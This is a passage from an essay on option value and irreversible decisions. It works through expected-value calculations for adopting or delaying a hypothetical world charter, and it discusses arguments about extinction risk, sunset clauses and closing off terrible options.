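A definition can mislead people here, because under a strict identity standard even a charter that people repeal after a week is irreversible. Governments that treated every "irreversible" act as if it had no remedy would wait even if *c* were 1, and would get 50 instead of 59.6.

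A definition can be too generous as well. Suppose repeal would cost only 10, but the charter produces a contented world whose people probably won't try it. If *r* is the chance that they repeal a bad charter, adopting now is worth

60 − 0.4 × [10*r* + 100(1 − *r*)] = 20 + 36*r*.

This is more than 50 only if *r* is above 83 percent. If it is 10 percent, three people who agree on all these facts could still reach different decisions because they define reversibility differently:

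| What counts as reversible | Chance of repeal used | Value of adopting now | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since time has passed | 0 | 20 | Wait |
| Whatever people could undo if they tried | 100 percent | 56 | Adopt |
| Whatever people are likely to undo | 10 percent | 23.6 | Wait |

The governments should use 10 percent because they are choosing between possible futures, and in most of the bad ones nobody will repeal the charter.

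### If later people don't use the option well

Waiting also relies on later people to act. Suppose there is a probability *q* that they fail to adopt even a good charter after the trial, perhaps because they are too divided to agree. Waiting is then worth 60(1 − *q*) − 10. Adopting now is again worth 20 if nobody can repeal the charter, so waiting is better only if *q* is below 50 percent.

If later people fail by doing nothing, that is fairly harmless. But they might instead adopt the charter regardless of what the trial showed, or a would-be dictator might take over and adopt the charter only if it was bad for everyone else.

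| What later people do if they fail | Value of waiting | *q* at which waiting loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the trial and adopt the charter | 50 − 40*q* | 75 percent |
| Never adopt it | 50 − 60*q* | 50 percent |
| Adopt it only if it is bad | 50 − 100*q* | 30 percent |

An option is worth keeping only if someone later will be able to use it, will know enough to use it well, and will want to. Bostrom's case for keeping options open includes similar conditions. He wants humanity to gain much more knowledge, better judgment, a greater ability to coordinate, and more technology and resources, without corrupting its values on the way. Leaving things as they are might not achieve any of this.

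These conditions are hardest to meet in bad futures. Some people argue that even those who doubt humanity's future will be good should want to prevent extinction, because nobody can reverse it, whereas a surviving humanity could later decide to end itself. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* argues that people in a terrible future are very unlikely to have the ability or the motivation to make that decision well. If they had both, their world would probably not be so terrible.

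The post quotes Lukas Gloor as saying that if wise and altruistic people control the future, they will already have prevented most of the bad outcomes. Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, partly because our descendants will know more than we do. The post recommends putting some effort now into making the future better if humanity survives, but it doesn't recommend raising the risk of extinction.

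The same problem affects the charter if people can repeal it. Suppose they would have a 90 percent chance of repealing a good charter if they ever wanted to, because it protects elections and a free press, but only a 5 percent chance of repealing a bad one, which protects neither. People need repeal only if the charter is bad, so the correct figure is 5 percent, which gives adopting now a value of about 22. Governments that used the average, 56 percent, would value it at about 40.

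One remedy is to make the charter end unless people renew it. Forethought suggests such clauses for major international laws and treaties. Suppose the charter lapses after fifty years, people have a 90 percent chance of renewing a good one, and a bad one does 10 units of harm before it lapses. Adopting it now is worth 54 − 4 = 50, while waiting for the trial and relying on equally dependable people is worth 44. But if the rulers under a bad charter always manage to renew it, the value of adopting now falls to 54 − 40 = 14, which is worse than a charter with no expiry date. The clause is therefore useful only if rulers can't evade it.

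### Waiting can also close options

Critics of the case for keeping options open point out that waiting can also cause irreversible losses. With climate change, both waiting and cutting emissions early can do so, and Sunstein adds that a shift to nuclear power may cause irreversible harms too. Fisher concluded that we can't determine from the theory alone whether uncertainty is a reason for earlier or later action on climate change.

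In the charter example, the chance to create a world government might exist only for a few years after a great war. If there is a 50 percent chance that it disappears during the trial, waiting is worth only 20, the same as in the case where later people failed to act. The danger of waiting is greater if it risks a catastrophe. Suppose an unregulated world might destroy itself during the trial, that this would be a loss of 1,000, and that any charter, good or bad, would prevent it. Adopting the charter now is better if the risk is above about 3 percent.

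This is a good objection to treating delay as automatically safe, but it doesn't refute Arrow and Fisher. They assign extra value to whichever choice leaves people better able to respond to what they learn. *How to make the future better* suggests delaying events that could force civilization onto one path, but acknowledges that some of its proposals may conflict with reducing existential risk.

In Forethought's example of such a conflict, creating a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also make the future 5 percent less valuable at all later times, because it would permanently reduce diversity and increase control over citizens. If the future is otherwise worth 100, refusing is worth 99 on average and accepting 95. Someone who counted only existential catastrophes would still accept, since a 5 percent loss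 is too small to be one, while someone who counted every permanent loss by its size would refuse.

### Good changes and terrible options

Some irreversible changes are good, so avoiding all of them would be a mistake. Sunstein notes that irreversibility is a reason for special precautions only if the change is for the worse. In the charter example, if the probability that the charter is good is *p*, adopting it now is worth 200*p* − 100 and waiting is worth 100*p* − 10, so adopting now is better if *p* is above 90 percent. At 99 percent, the governments would get 98 by adopting now and 89 by waiting.

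A defender of keeping options open can agree with all of this but question the 99 percent. People have often been certain of things that turned out to be wrong, as many slaveholders were that slavery was just. Governments should therefore ask what they could learn that would change their minds. They can easily imagine a reason to reconsider the charter, such as a regional government that starts jailing its opponents. It is very hard to think of a discovery that would justify enslaving people, so the option to restore slavery has almost no value to anyone who would use it well.

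Keeping every option open can also do harm, because it includes keeping the option to restore slavery, start a nuclear war or found an enforced world tyranny. If there is a 2 percent chance that someone will use an option to cause a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from keeping it is 20. A comment on the post about option value calls this "option disvalue". Another adds that the argument works best when the options are one's own, because humanity as a whole might use them in ways that would horrify the person who preserved them.

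Supporters of open futures can reply that they never meant to preserve every option. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill describes a condition he calls "viatopia", from which society can guide itself toward the best outcomes. Many futures are still possible there and many moral views can flourish, but existential risk is very low, and people make major decisions through careful reflection. Closing off catastrophes helps keep the better options open.

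Deciding which other options to close is harder, because people disagree about what is terrible. A religious majority might want to make apostasy impossible, and would call this removing a terrible option. One safeguard is to close an option permanently only if using it would take away other people's ability to choose. This rule would permit a permanent ban on slavery but not on changing one's religion. It would also count against a world charter that nobody could repeal, even one that was probably good.

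Spiekermann lists option value alongside two other reasons to avoid an irreversible loss: people care about some goods lasting beyond their own lives, and they may have duties to future generations. For example, recording a language before its last speakers die keeps open the option of learning it. Even if nobody will ever want to learn it, the speakers may still have good reason to want the recording.
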